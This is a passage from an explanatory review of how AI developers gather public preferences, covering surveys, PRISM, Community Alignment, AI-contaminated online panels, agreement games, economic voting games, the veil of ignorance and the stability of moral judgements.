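OpenAI had run into similar problems two years earlier, when it gave ten teams $100,000 grants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. These optimists also tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave, so an online sample could make the public look more satisfied than it is.

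Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology. Recruiting them was not always enough. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions both online and in person, but speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other major Philippine languages poorly. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African artists and designers for contributing to machine learning about their work.

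Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI concluded that organisers should look for deeper values that change slowly, and repeat the exercise often enough to notice real changes. Results can also change overnight because people answered carelessly or different people took part, so frequent changes do not prove that the public changed its mind.

The teams also found that a representative sample does not guarantee that a minority influences the result. In every session one team ran, a small group felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions. Majority voting produced rules that this group strongly opposed. The same team had more success when it looked for rules with support across political parties. Every guideline from its US participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and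 independents.

### How the choice of people changes the winning model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured how much it matters who rates a chatbot's answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The British and American participants included samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants typed their own requests, received replies from up to four of 21 AI models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about personal values and two about a controversial subject.

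The models' rankings changed with the raters' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random groups of 100 people varied considerably. Rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation. A small open model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

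The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a group from the US sample, picked the model that the group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a poor model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole sample at least as well as those chosen by the groups drawn from all of it, but suited non-white people less well.

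Even a survey with a perfect sample would not have found a model that most people preferred. In the United States, if each person saw the most popular model beside three random others, it would be the favourite only 45% of the time (chance would be 25%). A company that offers everyone the same model will therefore disappoint many people.

PRISM also provides some evidence that the answers people like can differ from the rules they endorse. Before their conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were in an AI. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, though Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may explain this.

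PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Prolific's members outside Britain and the United States were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers set quotas to represent each world region more equally. Global Dialogues also works with Prolific, so it may face the same imbalance.

### How the choice of answers limits what people can say

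Researchers at Meta tried to fill these gaps with larger national samples. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), they surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. YouGov matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education, region and, in the United States, race. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for travel advice, and chose among four replies to each. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third balanced them.

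Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasise physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. On the first dimension, for example, someone who tells a chatbot about a loss might want comfort that draws on faith, or might prefer a secular reply.

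On these dimensions, people differed a lot within each country, but the countries closely resembled one another. This is surprising, because the World Values Survey finds large differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests bring out fewer national differences than questions about God or abortion. However, people in the United States chose the default reply 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A developer who tested Llama only on Americans would have overestimated its appeal in the other four countries.

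Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default reply, which usually leaned the same way as the models.

Dropping those choices also leaves few answers per person. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, so an American who chose the default 61% of the time would have five or six scored answers left, or about three per dimension. With three answers, even someone who chose at random would miss the exact midpoint about three-quarters of the time, so some of the variety among people may be noise. Each model's score averages its replies to all the relevant requests, so the models would look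 more alike than people even if their values varied just as much. The direction in which the models lean is firmer evidence than their similarity.

This lean is a problem for anyone who collects preferences by showing people AI-written answers, because even a representative sample of people cannot choose an answer they are not shown. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

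To test whether more varied replies help with training, they used an AI judge to pick replies that fitted a given value, then tried to train models towards it. With ordinary replies, even from 21 different models, the trained versions beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied replies, the trained versions won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge replaced people in both the training and the test, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data but not whether users would like the result.

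The researchers used the varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The participants were paid workers from a data-labelling platform, separate from the 15,000 people in the national samples. Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoid calling it representative.

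### When an AI answers the survey

A well-designed sample is of little use if the selected people do not write the answers themselves. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases that are often confused in the debate. A person may use a chatbot to help with some answers, hand a whole survey to an AI agent, or run agents that hold panel accounts and answer surveys unattended.

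The evidence is strongest for participants using chatbots to help them answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw clear signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions. It also cites a study in which up to 24% of workers used AI on a task after the researchers had asked them not to. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (Magalhaes and Wessel, 2025) identified 49 answers with signs of AI authorship in two surveys run through Prolific. The risk is greatest in online tasks that involve a lot of writing, where a 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported AI use at close to one third.

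In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete a whole survey and pass the usual quality checks. How often this happens on real panels is less certain. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 responses in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of the responses in 12 of the samples appeared to come from a machine. In the Amazon Mechanical Turk sample, about 16% did, but their poor quality suggested old-fashioned survey bots rather than AI agents. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the results because the company has not shared the tool.

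The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that another team found higher rates. Respondents failed tests for AI 6% of the time on Prolific, 10% on its competitor CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Verified humans failed 2% of the time, so some of the failures are false alarms. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, argues that dishonest humans are still the greater problem. His team traced many supposed bots to people abroad who were trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans.

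Even a small share of AI answers could skew a survey of values, because models tend to lean the same way. If people split evenly on a question, but 6% of the responses come from AI and all choose the same side, that side gets 0.94 × 50% + 6% = 53%. Collecting more responses with the same share of AI would not reduce this error. A developer who trained a model on such a survey would be training it partly on the answers of earlier models.

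Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detection works well against simple uses of AI but much less well against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several behavioral signals worked considerably better than any existing detector of AI-written text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends that researchers give explicit instructions about AI, ask respondents whether they used it, record typing patterns, and include attention checks that require written answers. Magalhaes and Wessel want researchers to combine automated checks with human reading and to report their findings openly.

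Panel companies can also verify identities and follow each member's behaviour across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues argue that this makes running unattended agents on a well-managed panel much harder than getting an agent through a single survey, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood suggests that researchers may have to return to older methods, such as recruiting people by postal address. That would cost more but also reach people who never join an online panel.

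## Controlled experiments on games, rewards and seeing other people's answers

Even a representative sample can give different answers when the format of a question changes. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different versions of a task, as Bigman and Gray did when they added an equality option to the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

### Games that reward agreement

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP game, an early success in collecting data through play. The game pairs two strangers at random, shows them the same picture and gives them points when both type the same word. The players cannot communicate and have only the picture in common, so the easiest way to match is to type words that describe it, even though they are never asked to.

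In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. The labels were good. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 images, each with six labels from the game, to 15 people who had never played. On average, they said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the image, and they judged fewer than 2% of the labels unrelated to it.

The game's weakness is that players type obvious words. Von Ahn and Dabbish tried to prevent this by banning words that earlier pairs had already agreed on for the same picture, but players' answers were still often predictable. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played Google's version of the game without using the pictures. It guessed from the banned words alone, or from the most common labels when no words were banned, and matched its human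 partner on 69% of images.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) shows that if every match earns the same points and players want to match quickly, each player does best by thinking only of common words and typing the most common first, provided the other player does the same. Larger rewards for rarer words can reverse this. That remedy suits images because a rare word that two strangers both type is probably correct.

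Rewarding agreement causes more serious trouble when the question is about values. Suppose two strangers are asked whether an assistant should share its political opinions, and each earns a point if their answers match. Suppose also that 70% of players want it to stay neutral, and everyone knows this. A player who wants it to share opinions has a 70% chance of matching an honest partner by answering "neutral", but only a 30% chance by answering truthfully. If all players reason this way, the organisers will record 100% support for neutrality. If most players wrongly believe that others want an opinionated assistant, the same reasoning could lead everyone to report the minority's view.

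In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove more generally that paying two people to agree gives them a reason to report what is common knowledge between them rather than what each knows privately. Someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case the partner doesn't know the species, which is vague but true. But if a player wants an opinionated assistant and answers "neutral" to match a partner, the answer is false, and nothing in the data shows that the player misreported their preference.

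Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scoring scheme for unverifiable answers can reliably do better without restrictive assumptions about what the players know. The Bayesian truth serum relies on such assumptions. Rewarding rare answers more highly, as Jain and Parkes suggest for images, would not help either, because on a question with two options it would give people a reason to claim the less popular view.

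At least one game has used this incentive openly to study preferences. In Hacker and von Ahn's *Matchin* (2009), two players see the same two images, and each clicks on the one they think their partner would prefer. The game attracted tens of thousands of players and collected millions of judgements. This is a sensible way to find pictures most people will like, but a version about chatbot behaviour would measure what people think others want, which can differ from what they want themselves. OpenAssistant's volunteers had a milder form of the same incentive, because they earned points when others ranked their replies highly.

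### What points do to effort

Most gamified surveys avoid this problem because they reward participation, not agreement. For these surveys, the question is whether points and levels improve the data or just produce more of it.

In an experiment published in 2017, Elisa Mekler and colleagues randomly assigned people who were labelling images online to see points, levels, a leaderboard or no game elements. All three elements led people to produce more labels, and levels and the leaderboard had the largest effects. None of the three made the labels better or the task more interesting. A 2017 review of gamified surveys by Florian Keusch and Chan Zhang found that respondents tended to report more fun and satisfaction, but the effects on their behaviour were less consistent.

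This research offers little guidance on moral questions. An image label can be right or wrong, so researchers can check whether points made people careless. If a leaderboard shifted answers about affirmative action, neither the completion rate nor the time spent would reveal it. Researchers could test for this directly by giving a random half of participants a scored version of the same moral questions and comparing the two groups' answers. They could test the Moral Machine's shareable summary the same way, since some players may choose differently if they expect to show friends the result.

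### Votes in an economic game

In an economic game, players earn real money that depends on their own and other people's choices, so being generous costs them money. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used such a game to train an AI system on people's votes.

Four players receive coins in every round. One always gets 10, and the other three get the same amount as one another, which is between 2 and 10 depending on the version. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a shared fund, which grows by 60%. A "referee" then divides the fund. The researchers used three rules from political philosophy for comparison:

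- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back 1.6 times what he or she put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** players are paid according to the fraction of their own coins that they put in, so a poor player who gives everything earns as much as a rich player who does.

The table shows the payouts when one player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each. The three poorer players contribute everything in both cases.

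| Rule | Rich player puts in 10 | Rich player puts in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Rich 6.4, poor 6.4 each | Rich 4.4, poor 4.4 each |
| Libertarian | Rich 16, poor 3.2 each | Rich 8, poor 3.2 each |
| Liberal egalitarian | Rich 6.4, poor 6.4 each | Rich 2.5, poor 5.0 each |

Under both egalitarian rules, a rich player who contributes 10 coins gets back only 6.4. But if the rich player stops contributing, there is much less to share. A popular rule therefore has to help the poorer players without discouraging the richest one from contributing.

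Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. They then used an AI system to search by trial and error for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the AI's rule on new people, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

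| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It also beat human referees, even though these 61 former players had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Of the 244 people who experienced both, 63.3% preferred the AI. The closest contest was against the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal version of the game, where the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes, which was not reliably different from a tie.

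These votes are better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because players had experienced both rules and had money at stake. But the votes don't separate beliefs about fairness from self-interest, because players knew how many coins they would get and the amount never changed. In the unequal versions, three of the four players were poor, so a rule that favoured the poor could win on self-interest alone. The experiment also cannot show whether a poor player who became rich would vote the same way.

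Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started unequal, its rule paid mainly the three poorer ones. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the first AI's rule, so self-interest does not mean that players simply wanted the rule that took most from the rich.

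The researchers acknowledge that training on majority votes could favour the majority at the minority's expense. They say the risk is smaller in their game because the disadvantaged are the majority, which would not be true of, for example, a religious minority affected by a chatbot's rules. They present the method as a way to design policies, and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt them.

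A later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), trained an AI on results instead of votes. Groups of four drew money from a common pool that ran dry if they returned too little. The AI decided how much to offer each player, with the goal of maximising their total earnings. In the first experiment, with 640 people, earnings were about 150% higher than under the best of three simple rules. The researchers then wrote an explainable rule that imitated the AI's behaviour. This rule performed about as well and was more popular. A system trained only on results would not detect such a difference in popularity.

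### Choosing before knowing your own position

One way to reduce the influence of self-interest is to ask people to choose before they know how the choice will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. He predicted that people behind the veil would choose principles that favour the worst-off, and would still accept those principles once they learned their place in society.

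Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested both predictions in five online studies with 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four. The other three members were computer programs, though most participants believed they were people. Members had fields of different quality, and an AI assistant would help some of them. The participant chose the assistant's principle, either to help the most disadvantaged members or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. A random half of participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

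People behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. In the first study, with 239 people, their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high as those of people who knew their field. The two largest studies, with about 890 people each, are a better guide, and the odds ratios there were 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who knew their field chose this principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

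The veil's effect depended on wording. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of who would get what, and the veil had no reliable effect on the choice. They suggest that people need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may prompt people to think about fairness.

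To test whether participants kept their choices once they knew their positions, the researchers randomly assigned each of them a new field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative cases are people who had benefited from their principle but would be worse off under it in the new field. The percentages below come from the second study.

| First choice | Repeated it after choosing behind the veil | Repeated it after choosing with a known field |
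|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

Two-thirds of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by their choice. The extra round was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by doing so.

The gap between 66% and 30% could arise even if the veil did not change anyone's values or make them more committed. Everyone in the first row had started with a poor field. Those who knew this had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, and those who chose for that reason would switch when they moved to a good field. Those behind the veil did not know which choice would benefit them, so fewer of them had chosen selfishly. The result is still useful to a developer because it suggests that a choice made behind the veil better predicts what a person will accept later.

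People's explanations support the same conclusion. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and even less for political views. But participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

The participants lived in the United Kingdom and could choose between only two principles, a restriction that may matter as much as it did in the Moral Machine. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, in which 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income, including maximising average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues note that this earlier research found support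 for such mixed principles, and recommend offering them in future studies about AI.

### Seeing what other people chose

The harvesting game kept each choice private, but many websites show visitors how others have voted, which can change the result. The best-known evidence comes from MusicLab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. On its website, more than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly sent some visitors to a version without download counts and the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", each showing its own counts. In part of the experiment, the page also listed the most downloaded songs first.

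All eight worlds began with the same 48 songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Lerman (2026) explains in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that songs that were popular early became more visible and so attracted more downloads. A few songs dominated each world, and a song's quality, measured by its success without counts, poorly predicted its popularity.

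Jan Lorenz and colleagues found a related effect in 2011 with questions that have correct answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row, and paid them for accuracy. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

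An experiment at the Russian bank Sberbank suggests that other people's answers can shift moral answers too, though these might be harder to move than song choices or guesses about population density. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people a series of moral dilemmas. Some answered on a video call after hearing several actors all give the same unusual answer. Others heard the answer from what they believed was an AI, with or without a short justification. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. The answers were spoken and unanimous, which probably put more pressure on people than a tally on a screen would, so the study is stronger evidence that moral answers can shift than of how much a tally would shift them.

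A small effect could still matter on a large site. Suppose a website asks whether an assistant should stay neutral and shows a running tally. Opinion is evenly split, but one visitor in five votes for whichever side is ahead. If "neutral" happens to take an early lead and keeps it, it ends with 20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%. If the other side takes and keeps the lead, "neutral" ends with 40%. With 100,000 votes, the usual margin of error would be about ±0.3 points, but the first few visitors could change the result by 20 points.

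People can also have good reasons to change their minds after hearing from others, such as when someone mentions a case they had not considered. A tally gives them no such reason because it shows only which answer is popular. Organisers who want to know what people think independently should hide the tally until each person has voted, and avoid publishing running totals elsewhere. The Moral Machine, for example, did not show players how they compared with others until the end of the session. Organisers who want to display the tally anyway could hide it from a random group of visitors and compare the two sets of answers.

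### Comparing formats directly

Few studies have given people the same question about values in several formats. *CrowdKing* (Petrov, Lu and Beekman, 2025), a student project at Delft University of Technology, came close. It asked eight people recruited through Prolific to make fairness decisions in four formats: a plain question and a story in which the participant rules a kingdom, each with and without a request for written reasons.

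The answers changed with the format of the question. With the plain question, seven of the eight chose what the students classed as a proportional division, such as more food for the larger group. With the story, five of the six recorded answers were "equal" (a software error lost the other two). All eight chose "equal" when they had to give reasons, and in the combined format the answers were spread across "equal", "proportional" and "compromise". Petrov and colleagues suggest that stories encourage empathy and that writing reasons encourages reflection.

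The design cannot support either explanation, because the formats used different dilemmas. The plain questions included dividing food between groups of 40 and 20 people, while those that asked for reasons included grading two students who had contributed in different ways to the same project. Many people would favour a proportional split in the first case and equal grades in the second, whatever the format. "Compromise" was an option only in the combined format, so its appearance there is not evidence of deeper thought. The labels are also doubtful, since "equal" meant giving farmers 40% of the grain in one story and sending ten horses to a neighbouring kingdom in another.

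Petrov and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend a larger, better controlled study. Such a study would use the same dilemmas and options throughout and assign the format at random. It would also need to ask about AI behaviour, since none of the CrowdKing dilemmas mentioned an AI system. Participants described the stories and written reasons as more engaging than the plain questions, but the sessions took 10 to 15 minutes instead of the planned five, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants answers from thousands of people.

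## Do people give the same answer twice?

A person's answer can also change when the question and its format stay the same. Most surveys of values ask each person each question only once, so their organisers cannot tell how often this happens.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer twice when choosing which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Developers often use forced pairwise comparisons like these to collect preferences for AI systems.

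### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies on Prolific. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. The descriptions covered four features in the first study, such as child dependents and past serious crimes, and five in the second, such as the years of life a patient would gain and the years already spent on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the features and switched the patients between left and right to make repeats harder to recognise.

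The results cover only people who gave at least 300 answers, which was 19 of the 30 who joined the first study and 52 of the 82 who joined the second. People who keep returning for two weeks are probably more careful than average, so the true rate of switching may be higher.

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who chooses patient A 16 times out of 20 is 80% stable. The minimum is 50%, but someone who decided by coin toss all 20 times would average about 59%, because chance rarely produces an exact tie.

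| Repeated pair in the second study | Share of all choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the first study, only one repeated pair clearly divided people, and stability on it was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers on controversial pairs 10% to 18% of the time overall, but their figures for individual pairs range from about 10% to 14%. In the second study, only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

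Accidental choices were rare in the second study, where people had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also weren't rushing when they changed their answers. On the most evenly divided pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to depart from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds to repeat it. The amount of information seems to have mattered little, since people were 99% stable on one uncontroversial pair that differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

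The best predictor of whether someone would change their answer was how close the choice was for that person. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to give every feature a weight, then used the weights to score both patients. The smaller the gap between the scores, the more often the person switched (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43 on the controversial pairs). Some of this correlation could be an artifact of the method, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights. But *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) left those answers out of the calculation and found the same pattern among 404 people, who changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. Both studies inferred difficulty from people's choices and did not ask how hard a choice felt.

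### Trolley problems and chatbot replies

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The average reversal was 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgement.

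There is much less evidence on whether people judge AI replies consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the replies drew on personal details about them. Ten people judged 75 of these comparisons again three days later and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is at least ±11 points.

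These percentages are not directly comparable. If sessions are independent and everyone is equally stable, 86% stability means that two randomly chosen answers from the same person disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), because either answer can be the unusual one. Allowing for the differences between people that Boerstler and colleagues report (a standard deviation of about 14 points) lowers the figure to about 20%. On the same scale, the trolley judgements reversed 14% of the time and the preferences between chatbot replies changed 32% of the time, although the 32% includes people who moved to "about the same".

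### Why a majority can be steadier than its members

Suppose 60% of people want a neutral assistant and 40% do not, and 14% of all answers flip at random. The survey would record

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572

or about 57% for neutrality. Random flips pull the result towards 50%, but they cannot push it past 50% on average unless more than half of all answers flip. In a group of 1,000 with a true split of 600 to 400, the wrong side would almost never win.

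Errors in individual answers are more likely to change which side wins when the vote is close or the group is small. If the true split among the 1,000 were 510 to 490, the minority side would come out ahead about a quarter of the time. In a panel of five people whose true split is three to two, it would win 28% of the time. A model of a single person has no other people's answers to cancel out the errors.

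In the second controversial pair, patient A received only 52.9% of the choices. Boerstler and colleagues use this pair to show how instability makes a majority doubtful, but the small sample is a bigger problem. Even if nobody had changed their answer, a survey of 52 people would have a margin of error of about ±14 points.

A large sample keeps the majority verdict accurate only if people who change their answers are equally likely to do so in either direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that this condition did not hold in two datasets of the kind companies use for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings). Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point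 scale. Some close verdicts would have changed by chance with fewer raters, but chance is a less likely explanation for such a large shift in the averages.

### Does a person's way of deciding change?

Boerstler and colleagues also used the pairs that did not repeat. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average. For simulated people who always followed one fixed set of rules, they matched on 88.6%.

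The best-fitting model of a person therefore changed between sessions more than the method's limits would explain. People may not have adopted a new way of deciding, because switching answers at random on close decisions would also produce different models. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. This comparison exaggerates the change within a person, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all their sessions, up to 600 answers each, and the session models on about 60.

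Keswani and colleagues' larger study found better evidence of real change. Models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, which random switching alone would not cause. Some people increasingly relied on the feature they cared about most, while others kept changing how they weighted each feature. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Much of this is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will be wrong 14% of the time. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also increased as people made more choices after the model was trained.

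### How people explain their kidney choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about their reasons for choosing between patients, using two pairs of patients on which earlier participants had often changed their answers (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Many models of moral choice, including the one that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine players' choices, multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. The interviewees often described less regular reasoning. For some, it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Some thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter, or cared about dependents only if the patient was young. On hard pairs, some decided by a single feature and others gave each patient points.

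A hypothetical example shows how a simple model can go wrong. Someone gives a patient one point for every ten years of life gained and one point for having dependents, however many. A model is fitted to this person's choices between patients with no dependents and patients with one, and it assigns a point to each dependent. The next choice is between a patient who has three dependents and would gain 10 years and a patient who has one dependent and would gain 20. The model scores them 4 and 3 and picks the first, but the person scores them 2 and 3 and picks the second.

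It is less clear how often such cases make predictions wrong. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, flexible models that can represent thresholds predicted 89% of a person's answers on average, but giving the simpler Bradley-Terry model the raw values as well as the differences hardly improved its fit. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) built models from the kinds of rules people report, tested them on the same kidney data and found high accuracy. But a model can predict a choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it, and people's accounts of their reasoning can also be wrong. In the larger study, the people with the steadiest answers said they considered more features than their choices reflected.

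### Why answers change

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each would call for different treatment of the data.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: people get tired or misread the question | They switch on clear cases too | Repeat the question and keep each person's most frequent answer |
| Indifference: both options seem equally good | They choose "either" if they can, and a slight improvement to one option settles the matter | Record a tie |
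| Learning: people work out their view as they go | Changes last, and people can give reasons for them | Give later answers more weight |
| Construction: people build a preference while answering | Answers follow the wording, the order or whatever is most noticeable | Ask in several ways and rely on what stays the same |

Simple carelessness can explain only a little of the switching. Half of all random clicks would match a person's usual choice, so with 99% stability on the clear cases, at most about 2% of those answers could be random. Tiredness could still cause more switching on hard cases, which take more thought.

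Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons. In a third round, 241 returning participants gave usable answers. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse it again, whereas a considered change should usually last. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

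Learning still seems to play some part. Four of the 20 kidney interviewees changed their opinion while explaining it. One had ruled out the number of hours a patient could work, then decided that it was a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues think the people who came to rely on fewer features may have been forming a clearer view, or may just have been tired. Choices alone cannot distinguish the two, so a developer could mistake tiredness for learning and give extra weight to the answers people gave when they were most tired.

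The idea that people build preferences while answering comes from psychology. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of evidence for it, such as people choosing differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". They distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give despite having no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers on political issues were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes from training data or give them less weight, but keep constructed preferences as weak evidence. Constructed preferences could also explain some of the switching between kidney patients, because the features appeared in a different order each time.

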